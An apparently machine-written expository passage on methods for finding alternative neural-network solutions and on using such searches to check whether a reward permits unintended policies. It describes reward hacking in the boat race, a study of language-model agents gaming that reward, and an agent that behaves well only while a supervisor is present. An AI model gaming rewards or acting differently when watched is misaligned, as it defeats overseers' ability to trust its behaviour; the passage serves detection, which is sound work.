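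Penalizing a new network for resembling earlier ones can widen the search. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks from different seeds and initial sizes to add up one of two noisy signals. All 40 learned the same kind of solution, which stored the running total along a line of nearly fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network with a penalty based on how well a linear function of its activity could predict an earlier network's activity. The new network used oscillating activity instead.

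The penalty measures how well the new network's activity predicts the earlier network's, and this direction matters. If it were reversed, the new network could lower the score by keeping the old solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity. Adding that activity doesn't help here, because the earlier network's activity could still be predicted from the old solution.

Huang and colleagues compared their walks with a penalty applied directly to the trained memory network. For any limit on the training loss, the walks changed the representation more. The penalised network exceeded the limit within 20 steps and changed most while its loss was high, then returned to a low loss. This is a disadvantage if the network must keep working throughout, but it could help a search get past a barrier. Huang and colleagues also alternated walks with retraining under a similar penalty, which gave a chain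 of eight networks that all solved the memory task. Each new network differed more in its dynamics from every earlier one than two ordinary seeds differ from each other.

### Searching for policies with unintended aims

Both Ridge Rider and Hessian Null Space Continuation could help designers check whether a reward also permits unwanted behaviour. One example is enough to show that it does. The three exploiting endpoints prove that the boat race's reward doesn't distinguish laps from stepping back and forth, but they don't show that the original policies tended to exploit it. Those policies had trained on a different score and went round the track.

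Failing to find an exploit is much weaker evidence. Ridge Rider can miss one that lies behind a barrier or along a flat direction, and a walk can miss one in another valley. A walk that holds the return steady is also poorly suited to finding exploits that earn more than the intended behaviour. Ordinary training on the proxy reward is a better test for those, and it finds the one in the boat race. The walk is more useful when training has produced acceptable behaviour and the designers want to know what other behaviour would earn the same return.

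Someone also has to recognise the unwanted policy. The hidden score made this easy in the boat race, but most real tasks have no such score, and a large difference in actions may be harmless, like the fly's new way of following an odour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents on the boat race, but nobody appears to have used either search method on such an agent.

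Policies that misbehave only in situations outside the sample are the hardest to expose. Leike and colleagues include a game in which a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can tell whether one is. If the supervisor is present in every sampled episode, neither the return nor the measured difference in actions depends on what the agent does when the supervisor is away. The search could then change that behaviour without anyone noticing, or leave an existing fault in place. To detect the fault, the designers would have to include episodes without the supervisor and score them by whether the agent does what they want.
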